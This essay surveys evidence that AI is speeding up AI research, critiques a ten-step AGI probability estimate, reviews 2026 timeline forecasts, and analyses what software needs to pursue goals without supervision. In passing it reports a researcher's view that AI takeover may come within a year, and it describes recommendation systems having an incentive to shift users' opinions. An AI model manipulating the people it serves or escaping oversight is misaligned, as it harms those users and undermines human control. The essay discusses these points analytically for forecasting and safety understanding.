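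METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR says a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

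The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at the old rate. That interpretation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included.

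METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, although Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence left out. It reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. The best available evidence on whether compute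 is holding back AI-assisted research is therefore not public.

The finding is compatible with the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. METR measured how fast models are improving while Anthropic keeps adding chips and staff, whereas self-sustaining acceleration means that growth would keep speeding up without those additions. A feedback loop with a total strength below 1 can still make progress much faster than it would be without AI. But most of the data behind the 9% predate the models METR examined, and the number may have risen since.

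### How much extra labour a doubling takes

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute still grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this increase in algorithmic progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

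Labour is only one input to algorithmic progress. With σ = 1 and equal weights, effort grows with the square root of labour, so raising effort two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so Cotra puts the increase now needed at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

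The answer depends heavily on the assumed weights. If compute's weight were 0.20, as Douglas and Verstyuk estimated, a two- to threefold increase in effort would take only 2.4 to 3.9 times the labour.

It depends even more on σ. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, unlimited labour can only double research effort, so algorithmic progress could at most double and overall progress could be at most 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.4 with other developers' models is below that limit, but its central estimate of two is above it. If the central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, compute and labour are probably better substitutes than σ = 0.5 implies, at least over the range that Anthropic has covered. This is weak evidence about what would happen with a hundred times more labour. AI may also have reduced the compute that experiments need, for example by writing faster code, which has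 the same effect as adding chips.

Other estimates of how much AI helps vary widely. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in March 2026 about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR considers such surveys flawed because people find numerical questions of this kind hard to answer.

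Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to measure σ directly. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more labour and others more experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using AI labour would make the experiment easier to run, because the laboratory would not have to move human staff. A cruder option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with both.

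### Narrow and broad acceleration

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by splitting capability into two kinds. Narrow capability is the ability to improve algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to produce value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. Models could therefore improve faster and faster at optimising training code while their ability to run a business or manage a patient's care improved at the old rate.

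Whether more of one input can make up for a shortage of another probably depends on how easily a program can check the results. For example, an AI system that speeds up a piece of training code can run both versions and compare the times. Faster algorithms may do less for work that needs scarce data or slow feedback from the world. Cunningham and colleagues expect the first gains in software, mathematics and games, where results are easy to check.

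Even the narrow loop may run only for a while. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to zero would make training twice as efficient, but progress would then stall until AI could help with the other. Progress also stalls when there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely to come in growth spurts.

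Faster progress in one narrow area could also spread to others. A system optimising for benchmarks might, for instance, discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its own parameters during deployment. Such an algorithm would reduce the need for data in many other kinds of work, including jobs where present models cannot learn from experience.

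## Whether the odds of each condition can be multiplied together

Forecasters often estimate the chance of a complicated event by listing everything that has to happen first, giving each item a probability and multiplying the probabilities. This method can produce very small numbers for advanced AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten steps and arrived at 0.4%. But the steps are clearly not independent, because compute helps researchers find better algorithms and more capable models speed up research.

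### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The judges' estimates of the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

Transformative AGI, as the essay defines it, requires much more than being as clever as a person. The system must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for at most $25 an hour, and be in use on a large scale by 2043. The hourly price covers running the model, a share of its training and a robot body where the job needs one. A system that wrote best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers would not count if it took enormous computing power to run.

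| Step | Probability | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | progress is fast, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | people learn many skills through years of trial and correction |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | costs must fall about 100,000-fold |
| Cheap, capable robots become common | 60% | basic tasks remain unsolved after decades of effort |
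| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | AGI might need anything from 100,000 to a billion silicon wafers |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | fears about jobs and security would push governments to act |
| Warnings from AI do not delay it | 90% | an advanced system might itself advise slowing down |
| War does not derail it | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, which makes most AI chips |
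| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | engineered diseases become easier to make |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | a severe one comes about every 200 years, and half would cause a long enough delay |

The first five steps multiply to 1.06% and the last five to 38%, which gives the total of 0.4%.

The lowest figure, for running costs, is based on the computation done by the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 chips. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-effective within 15 years, so most of the reduction in cost would have to come from AI needing far less computation than a brain. They thought this possible, and gave an 80% chance that AI would need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computation as the brain.

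### What the chain rule requires

The multiplication rests on a theorem of probability called the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given that". The rule holds whether or not the events influence each other, but a forecaster who uses it must estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. Each step must also be necessary, since otherwise the outcome could occur without it and the product would be too low.

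Suppose ten conditions each have an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Now suppose they all depend on a shared factor, such as whether AI greatly speeds up research, but are otherwise independent. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case each condition has a 98% chance. If it doesn't, each has a 62% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is (0.98¹⁰ + 0.62¹⁰) / 2, or about 41%.

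The chain rule gives the same 41% if the forecaster estimates each condition's probability assuming the earlier ones have been met. The first condition has an 80% chance. Once it has been met, the favourable case looks more likely, so the second has an 84% chance. The third has an 88% chance, and the tenth has a 97% chance. Using 80% for all ten would give about 11%, roughly a quarter of the correct figure.

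Dependence between conditions can also lower the chance that all of them are met. If we know only that each of ten conditions has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten could be anything from zero to 80%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think progress toward AGI would make war and regulation more likely, because rival states and threatened workers would react to it. They lowered their estimates of the chance of avoiding each one to account for this.

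### Whether the figures are fully conditional

The essay applies the first requirement in its 46% estimate for chip and power production, which assumes a world already on track for AGI, where investors build factories and power stations far faster than in 2023. Without that assumption, the estimate would have been much lower.

Critics nevertheless found estimates that seemed to be based on the world of 2023. The 70% for war depends heavily on Taiwan. But if chip production has grown massively, as the fifth step requires, many of the new factories will probably be elsewhere, so an invasion of Taiwan would do less damage. The authors accepted that they might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories. Their estimate for depressions has a similar weakness because it starts from a historical rate, and an economy in which AI already did much of the work could behave quite differently.

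The timing of the steps also makes it hard to multiply their odds. If the first five have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then when they do happen by that date it will usually be near the deadline, with little time left for anything to go wrong afterwards. The authors replied that the last five steps describe earlier interruptions to a world that would otherwise have succeeded. That is coherent, but it makes the probabilities of those steps depend on when AGI would have arrived. The essay advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the risk of derailment substantially. If the risk were spread evenly over twenty years, the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment would be 78% over five years and 38% over the full twenty. Fast progress in software would therefore raise the odds of half the steps on the list.

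### Whether every step is necessary

AI systems that learned only as fast as people could still take over nearly all work eventually, so faster learning is necessary only if they must do so by a given date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, any faster than a human chef can. If complex professions take 20 to 30 years of such practice, a system invented in the 2030s would not learn them by that date.

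Critics answered that ten thousand copies of a system can practise at once and pool what they learn. The authors agreed that this works for the board game Go, where a computer can simulate and score games with little computing power. They doubted that it would work as well for driving, where companies had spent billions of dollars on test fleets, or for teaching children to swim.

The essay repeats the calculation for 2100, dropping the step about faster learning and raising most of the other probabilities, and gets 41%. It presents this as evidence that its method is not bound to give a low answer. The result does show that the tight deadline accounts for much of the pessimism, but it can't show that the figures for 2043 are right.

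The disagreement about robots is mostly about what is being forecast. Software could hire people to do physical work, but the paper would not count that work as automated, because people would still be doing it. The paper invites readers to set any step they consider unnecessary to 100%. Removing the robot step this way raises the combined probability to 0.7%. Someone worried about a few superhuman but very expensive systems might also remove the steps about running costs and chip production, which raises it to 9%. The choice of definition alone can therefore change the answer more than twentyfold.

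### Surpluses, shortfalls and lucky breaks

Multiplying also misleads when a surplus in one quantity can make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose success requires only that the sum of five independent quantities be above average, and each quantity is as likely to be any given amount above its average as below it. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2, so a forecaster who required all five would greatly underestimate the chance of success.

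Critics said that the essay treated compute and algorithms as separate conditions. Within limits, a laboratory can get the same result from an efficient method on few chips or a wasteful method on many. The probability that the algorithms are good enough is therefore undefined until someone specifies how much compute they may use.

The authors replied that their third step already accounts for this tradeoff, because it combines a range of possible computing needs with a range of hardware improvements. They added that their 60% refers to algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. This answers part of the objection. But under that definition, a shortage of compute can lower the odds of the first, third and fifth steps, and it is hard to be sure that the estimates do not count it more than once.

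The list is also lopsided, because it includes extreme events that would slow progress, such as a war that destroys chip factories, but none that would speed it up. An arms race might pour money into AI, an economic boom could help as much as a depression could hurt, and an expensive early AGI might make the scientific discoveries needed for a cheap one. One critic proposed giving each of these three events a 5% chance of making AI arrive by the deadline when it otherwise wouldn't. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 14.5%. Even at 1% each, the total is 3.3%.

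The authors said they had not given these events separate probabilities, and that doing so was very reasonable. Still, 5% may be too high. If the first five steps have a 1% chance, most scenarios that miss the deadline miss it by a long way, so a boom or an arms race would have to speed up progress by decades. The comparison mainly shows that leaving anything off the list can greatly change a very small estimate.

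### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages, given Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and multiplied them. Once Trump had passed four stages, those figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that people should avoid the method altogether.

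He identifies three errors. Forecasters fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones, and even those who try usually adjust too little, because imagining four surprising victories changes a person's mind less than seeing them. They also overlook other routes to the outcome. Finally, they tend to give each stage a middling probability, so multiplying enough stages together makes any outcome look unlikely.

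The preference for middling figures is a particular danger when ten steps are multiplied together. The product reaches 50% only if the steps have a geometric mean of at least 93%, and a person who wrote down ten such figures would sound overconfident. The geometric mean in the 2023 essay is 58%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. They also point out that a starting guess of 50% is no more neutral than a low one, since AGI could be late in many distinct ways.

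"Fallacy" may be the wrong word. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had criticised, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of visitors who pass each stage of a purchase, and do better than by guessing the total. He wanted more examples before concluding that the method misleads people in general. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. But a business can measure how many visitors pass each stage, and tournament forecasters get regular feedback, whereas there are no past transitions to AGI against which to correct a figure of 60%.

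### Leaving out real steps

A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by inferring economic effects directly from an impressive demonstration. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to the essay, there was a global shortage of radiologists seven years later. Besides recognising patterns in scans, software had to handle rare conditions, communicate with physicians, work with each hospital's data and satisfy regulators.

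The essay collects similar predictions about self-driving cars, including eight from 2015 to 2023 in which Tesla's chief executive said success was at most two years away. A more recent example is software development, where AI tools increased the amount of code written far more than the number of releases.

Treating alternative routes to AGI as independent can overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. But if all ten need the same undiscovered learning method, they may all fail together, and the true figure could be close to 10%. With a list of requirements, ignoring a shared cause has the opposite effect and understates the chance that all of them are met.

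### The ten steps in late 2026

Progress since 2023 has made much of the essay's case for its first three figures outdated, at least for work done on a computer. The essay argued that something fundamental was missing from the algorithms, citing GPT-4's unreliability. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was completing software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Later models have gone further. It is still unclear whether these methods will extend to nearly all human work, but the lack of any visible path is no longer a good reason to doubt it.

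The argument about slow learning is also weaker now wherever a program can check results, because developers train models on huge numbers of attempts in parallel, over months instead of decades. This approach remains mostly untested for jobs that people learn through long contact with particular clients, patients or children.

The brain has proved a poor guide to the cost of running present models. At the essay's prices, $25 an hour buys about 10¹⁶ operations a second. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about two operations for each of its 23 billion active parameters to produce a token, so writing 100 tokens a second takes roughly 5 × 10¹² operations a second, about 2,000 times less. Other models are larger, and a hard task may need many of them working together, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for both. The essay allowed for this possibility. Its 16% estimate is now far too low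 for the tasks that models can already do, and nobody knows how much computation the remaining tasks will take.

Setting the first three steps to 100% raises the essay's total only to about 10%, which is the product of its odds for robots, chip production and avoiding the five kinds of derailment. Chip production has advanced the most of these. The essay expressed doubt that investors would commit enormous sums while returns were uncertain, but annual spending on chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion. Whether that is enough depends on how much computation AGI needs. Advances in language models do not settle whether cheap robots can do most physical jobs.

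The derailment steps, which require that no war, pandemic, depression or regulation stops progress, are harder to score because they could fail at any time but can't be counted as met until AGI or 2043 arrives. None of these events has stopped progress so far, but that is only weak evidence about the next seventeen years.

The essay's remaining defence of its low figures was that early AI would not speed up its own development very much. It noted that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, weakens that argument. One company doubling its rate of progress on well-specified tasks is still far from an explosion, but a speedup of this kind would raise several of the ten probabilities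 together.

### Current forecasts and what they define

The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The definition does not require robots or deployment across the economy, so several of the 2023 steps are no longer needed or become much easier.

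The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The chain rule justifies this multiplication, but the results are approximate because the figures being multiplied are medians of separate answers.

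AI models nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey had closed. Experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours, and superforecasters 3.5, for the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR put Mythos at 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to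 automate all white-collar work.

The two groups disagree mainly about how much AI will accelerate its own development. The November forecast also draws on METR's report, which appeared six months after the survey closed. The definitions can't explain the gap between the groups, because outperforming top experts is at least as demanding as outperforming 90th-percentile professionals.

That report changed the AI Futures forecasts abruptly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's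 forecasts only slightly. The group then calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, about five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a valid way to condition on new evidence if the model is right, but a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

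The agreement between its methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work. An error in either would shift several of the dates together.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also finds many sceptics.

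The AI Futures forecast for 2027 is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so it would no longer apply if a call for a pause succeeded. Suppose the 35–65% range has the same condition, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out arrival before 2028. Multiplying the range by the remaining 80% gives an overall range of 28–52%. The 20% would have to depend on how fast AI was improving, since governments and companies are more likely to slow down when progress alarms them.

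## What a program needs in order to pursue a goal without supervision

Whether a program will keep working toward a goal without supervision depends on a set of components, most of which existed long before language models. We can't predict this from capability forecasts, because even a system that outperforms every expert may do nothing between requests.

### Nine working parts

Suppose a shop wants a program to keep its website online all year with nobody watching. The program would need:

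- *A goal that selects among outcomes.* Something in the program must rank possible states of the world, or at least separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. Here, the site either loads or doesn't.
- *Observation.* The program has to find out which state it is in, for example by requesting the home page every minute.
- *Means of action.* It needs commands that can change the state, such as one that restarts the server.
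- *A trigger.* A person, a clock or an event such as a failed page request must start the activity.
- *A model of how actions change the world.* With one, the program can predict that a restart will fix the fault but log out every customer.
- *Planning.* The program uses such predictions to compare sequences of actions before taking any of them. It might wait for a quiet hour and then restart.
- *Memory.* Without a record of what it has tried, it may restart the same server all night.
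- *Error recovery.* It has to detect that an action failed and try something else.
- *Resources to keep running.* These include electricity, computing time, valid passwords and a hosting account that somebody pays for.

To pursue a goal, a program needs the goal itself, a way to observe, a way to act and a trigger. A program that observed nothing could still happen to produce the right outcome, but it could not respond if that outcome did not occur. The program also needs something to connect what it observes to what it does, and a fixed rule such as "if the page fails, restart" is enough.

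A model and planning become useful when the right action depends on consequences several steps ahead. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarises the standard hierarchy of agents from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. A thermostat, near the bottom, applies a rule to the temperature. A robot taxi, higher up, uses a model of the city to find a route that will get it to its destination on time, and a more sophisticated taxi also scores each route for cost and comfort.

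The longer a program runs without anyone checking on it, the more it needs memory, error recovery and lasting resources. A person can restart a five-minute job that crashed, but a program that runs alone for a year will encounter expired passwords, full disks and changed web pages, and must handle them itself. To work unsupervised, a program also needs a trigger that does not depend on a person.

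Typical versions of six systems have these parts to very different degrees:

| Part | Thermostat | Scheduled backup | Trading program | Computer worm | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | set temperature | none beyond its fixed steps | profit, as its rules define it | none stored, but its code makes it spread | answering the message | the assigned task |
| Observation | room temperature | files and their dates | prices, its own orders | reachable machines | the conversation | files, test results, error messages |
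| Action | heater switch | writing copies | buying and selling | copying itself | text only | editing files, running commands |
| Trigger | temperature change | clock | price change | arrival on a machine | user's message | user's request, sometimes a clock |
| Model | implicit in its design | none | sometimes a price forecast | none | broad, learned | broad, learned |
| Planning | none | none | little | none | only as text | yes, with revisions |
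| Memory | none | date of last backup | holdings, past trades | little or none | the conversation | history, saved notes |
| Error recovery | keeps heating while the room is cold | a retry at most | preset loss limits | other copies survive | mostly after the user objects | reads the error, tries again |
| Resources | owner's electricity | owner's computer | owner's capital, plus any profits | taken from infected machines | provider's servers | provider's servers, user's budget |

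A program evidently needs much less intelligence to act without supervision than to act well. The worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, needs less supervision than any of the others, although it has no model of the world and does not plan. It recovers poorly from errors but makes up for this by making many copies of itself, and nobody has to buy computing power for it because it uses the machines it infects. The chatbot, by contrast, has a broad model of the world and can write a good plan, but it cannot carry out the plan or start work by itself.

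The coding agent has every part in some form, but its trigger and resources usually depend on its user. Foster points out that analysts write a trading program's strategies in advance, while an agent built on a language model works out a course of action after it receives the goal.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) objects to lists of this kind because a system can have a model, memory, tools and goals without using them at the right moment. For example, a personal assistant might receive a critical warning from the user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Any of these could prompt it to act, so it has to judge whether to interrupt, wait or stay silent. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. Most current agents don't face it, because a request, an event or a schedule starts them.

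The objection is right that the parts have to work together. A stored goal has no effect unless the program compares it with what the program observes. But a program that judges badly when to act still acts, and is annoying or dangerous as a result. Even a simple clock is enough to trigger unsupervised activity.

### What counts as an agent

There is "no consensus on what defines an agent", according to Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir (2026) quote in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. The main definitions differ on whether a thermostat, the usual test case, is an agent.

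Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, distinguish autonomous agents from ordinary software. An autonomous agent must be part of its environment, and it must sense and act on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, in ways that affect what it senses later. A designer can supply the agenda. These conditions narrow Russell and Norvig's definition, which covers anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Every program meets that broader definition if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting.

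A payroll program fails this test because its payslips do not normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then waits for another call. A scheduled backup fails for similar reasons. Yet Franklin and Graesser counted the backup component of Sumpy, a program that maintained a Unix file system, as an agent because the component ran continuously and its actions changed what it sensed next. The definition requires a continuing loop between sensing and acting, whatever the program's job, so thermostats and computer viruses also pass. Franklin and Graesser accepted these results but thought the class was too large to be useful without further conditions.

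The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from prediction instead. *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to satisfy those wants. If the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, on Dennett's view the system really has beliefs and desires. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards".

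The method works on people, and on a chess computer that leaves a knight alone because capturing it would lose a rook. It also works on thermostats and, up to a point, on lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to ground. The method adds little for a thermostat, because anyone who knows how the device works can predict it just as well without mentioning beliefs. It adds more for a coding agent, because nobody can predict the agent's next command by reading its billions of parameters, but people can predict a good deal of its behavior by assuming it will try to make the tests pass.

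### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

The simplest case is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right therefore wins the cheese 70% of the time, and going left wins it 30% of the time. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will do so. An experimenter who changes the ice and the position of the cheese separately, and sees the mouse's choices respond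 to both, can infer which variable is a decision and which outcome the decision serves.

A thermostat fails the test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same distinction to systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally does not, because its parameters no longer change.

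Coding agents complicate this distinction because their behaviour can adapt within a session even though their parameters are fixed during use. If a command that normally saves a file began to delete it, the missing file would show up in the agent's history, and the model would probably stop using that command. Such an agent can therefore pass the causal test without its training process, at least for changes it can observe.

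The test can also reveal influence that designers meant to prevent. A recommendation system that maximises clicks has an incentive to push users toward opinions that make them easier to predict. To remove that incentive, co-author Tom Everitt and other colleagues had earlier proposed training the system on *predicted* clicks, from a model of the user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past user data. If recommended content changed people's opinions differently, that data would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommendations, so the system would still be adapting to how it influences people.

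The result of the test depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary and which variables they include. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges this, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is true of any definition of agency. The latter considers whether a system has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to pursue it, and finds that the answers for a thermostat depend on the observer's frame of reference. The choice of boundary matters for software that a company retrains every week on its users' behaviour, because each release might fail the causal test while the releases and the retraining together pass it.

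*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) defines an agent more strictly. An agent must measurably and persistently change its environment, pursue its objectives through several planned steps, and keep an updated record of the environment's state between interactions. This definition excludes thermostats, which only react, and basic chatbots, which only return text. It fits what most developers now mean by an agent, but it would also exclude a computer worm, which can do great harm without a plan. People who worry about unsupervised software therefore need to watch a wider class of programs than those Bent would call agents.

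### When pursuing goals requires a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent needs an internal model of the world if it handles a wide enough range of long goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that a machine can behave intelligently without any internal representation, by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. This approach does work for narrow goals, as thermostats and worms show.

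Researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes. Richens and colleagues define it as an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to next state s′, for every combination of s, a and s′.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
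- The agent sees the full state and, given the same history and goal, always takes the same action.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. At δ = 0 the agent is perfect.

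The conclusion is that anyone who can see how the agent would act under different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works 80% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.06 with 101, and 0.02 with 1,001. The probability can be estimated to within 0.06 even from an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it keeps up that rate for 1,001 sub-goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the probability is one in a thousand, the bound for the better agent at 101 sub-goals is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about such events.

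The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's key opens a sticky door with an unknown probability p, and we want to learn p from the robot's choices. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways over 100 attempts: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one with its first action, say by pressing a red or a blue button. Nothing it does later can change the door's odds, so a perfect robot commits to whichever result is more likely. At r = 0 it will almost certainly bet on "more", and at r = 100 it must bet on "at most". If we raise r one step at a time and the choice switches at about 80, p is about 0.8. An imperfect robot may switch early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

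A companion theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about how likely its actions are to work, because it only has to pick the best one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes the thermostat's model as implicit in its design, which is consistent with this result.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's last assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

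The theorem proves that the agent's behaviour across many goals contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans. It also applies only to agents that can handle many different goals, although the proof needs just a small set of them. A backup program can do one job for ten years without a model, which is consistent with the theorem. A program therefore needs a world model to pursue long goals flexibly, but not simply to pursue a goal for a long time.

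The assumption that the agent sees everything is unrealistic for software on the internet. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops it and also allows agents to act at random. The extended theorem requires δ below one-half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that bets between two sequences are enough for agents that see everything and don't act at random, so these agents need to be competent at far fewer goals.

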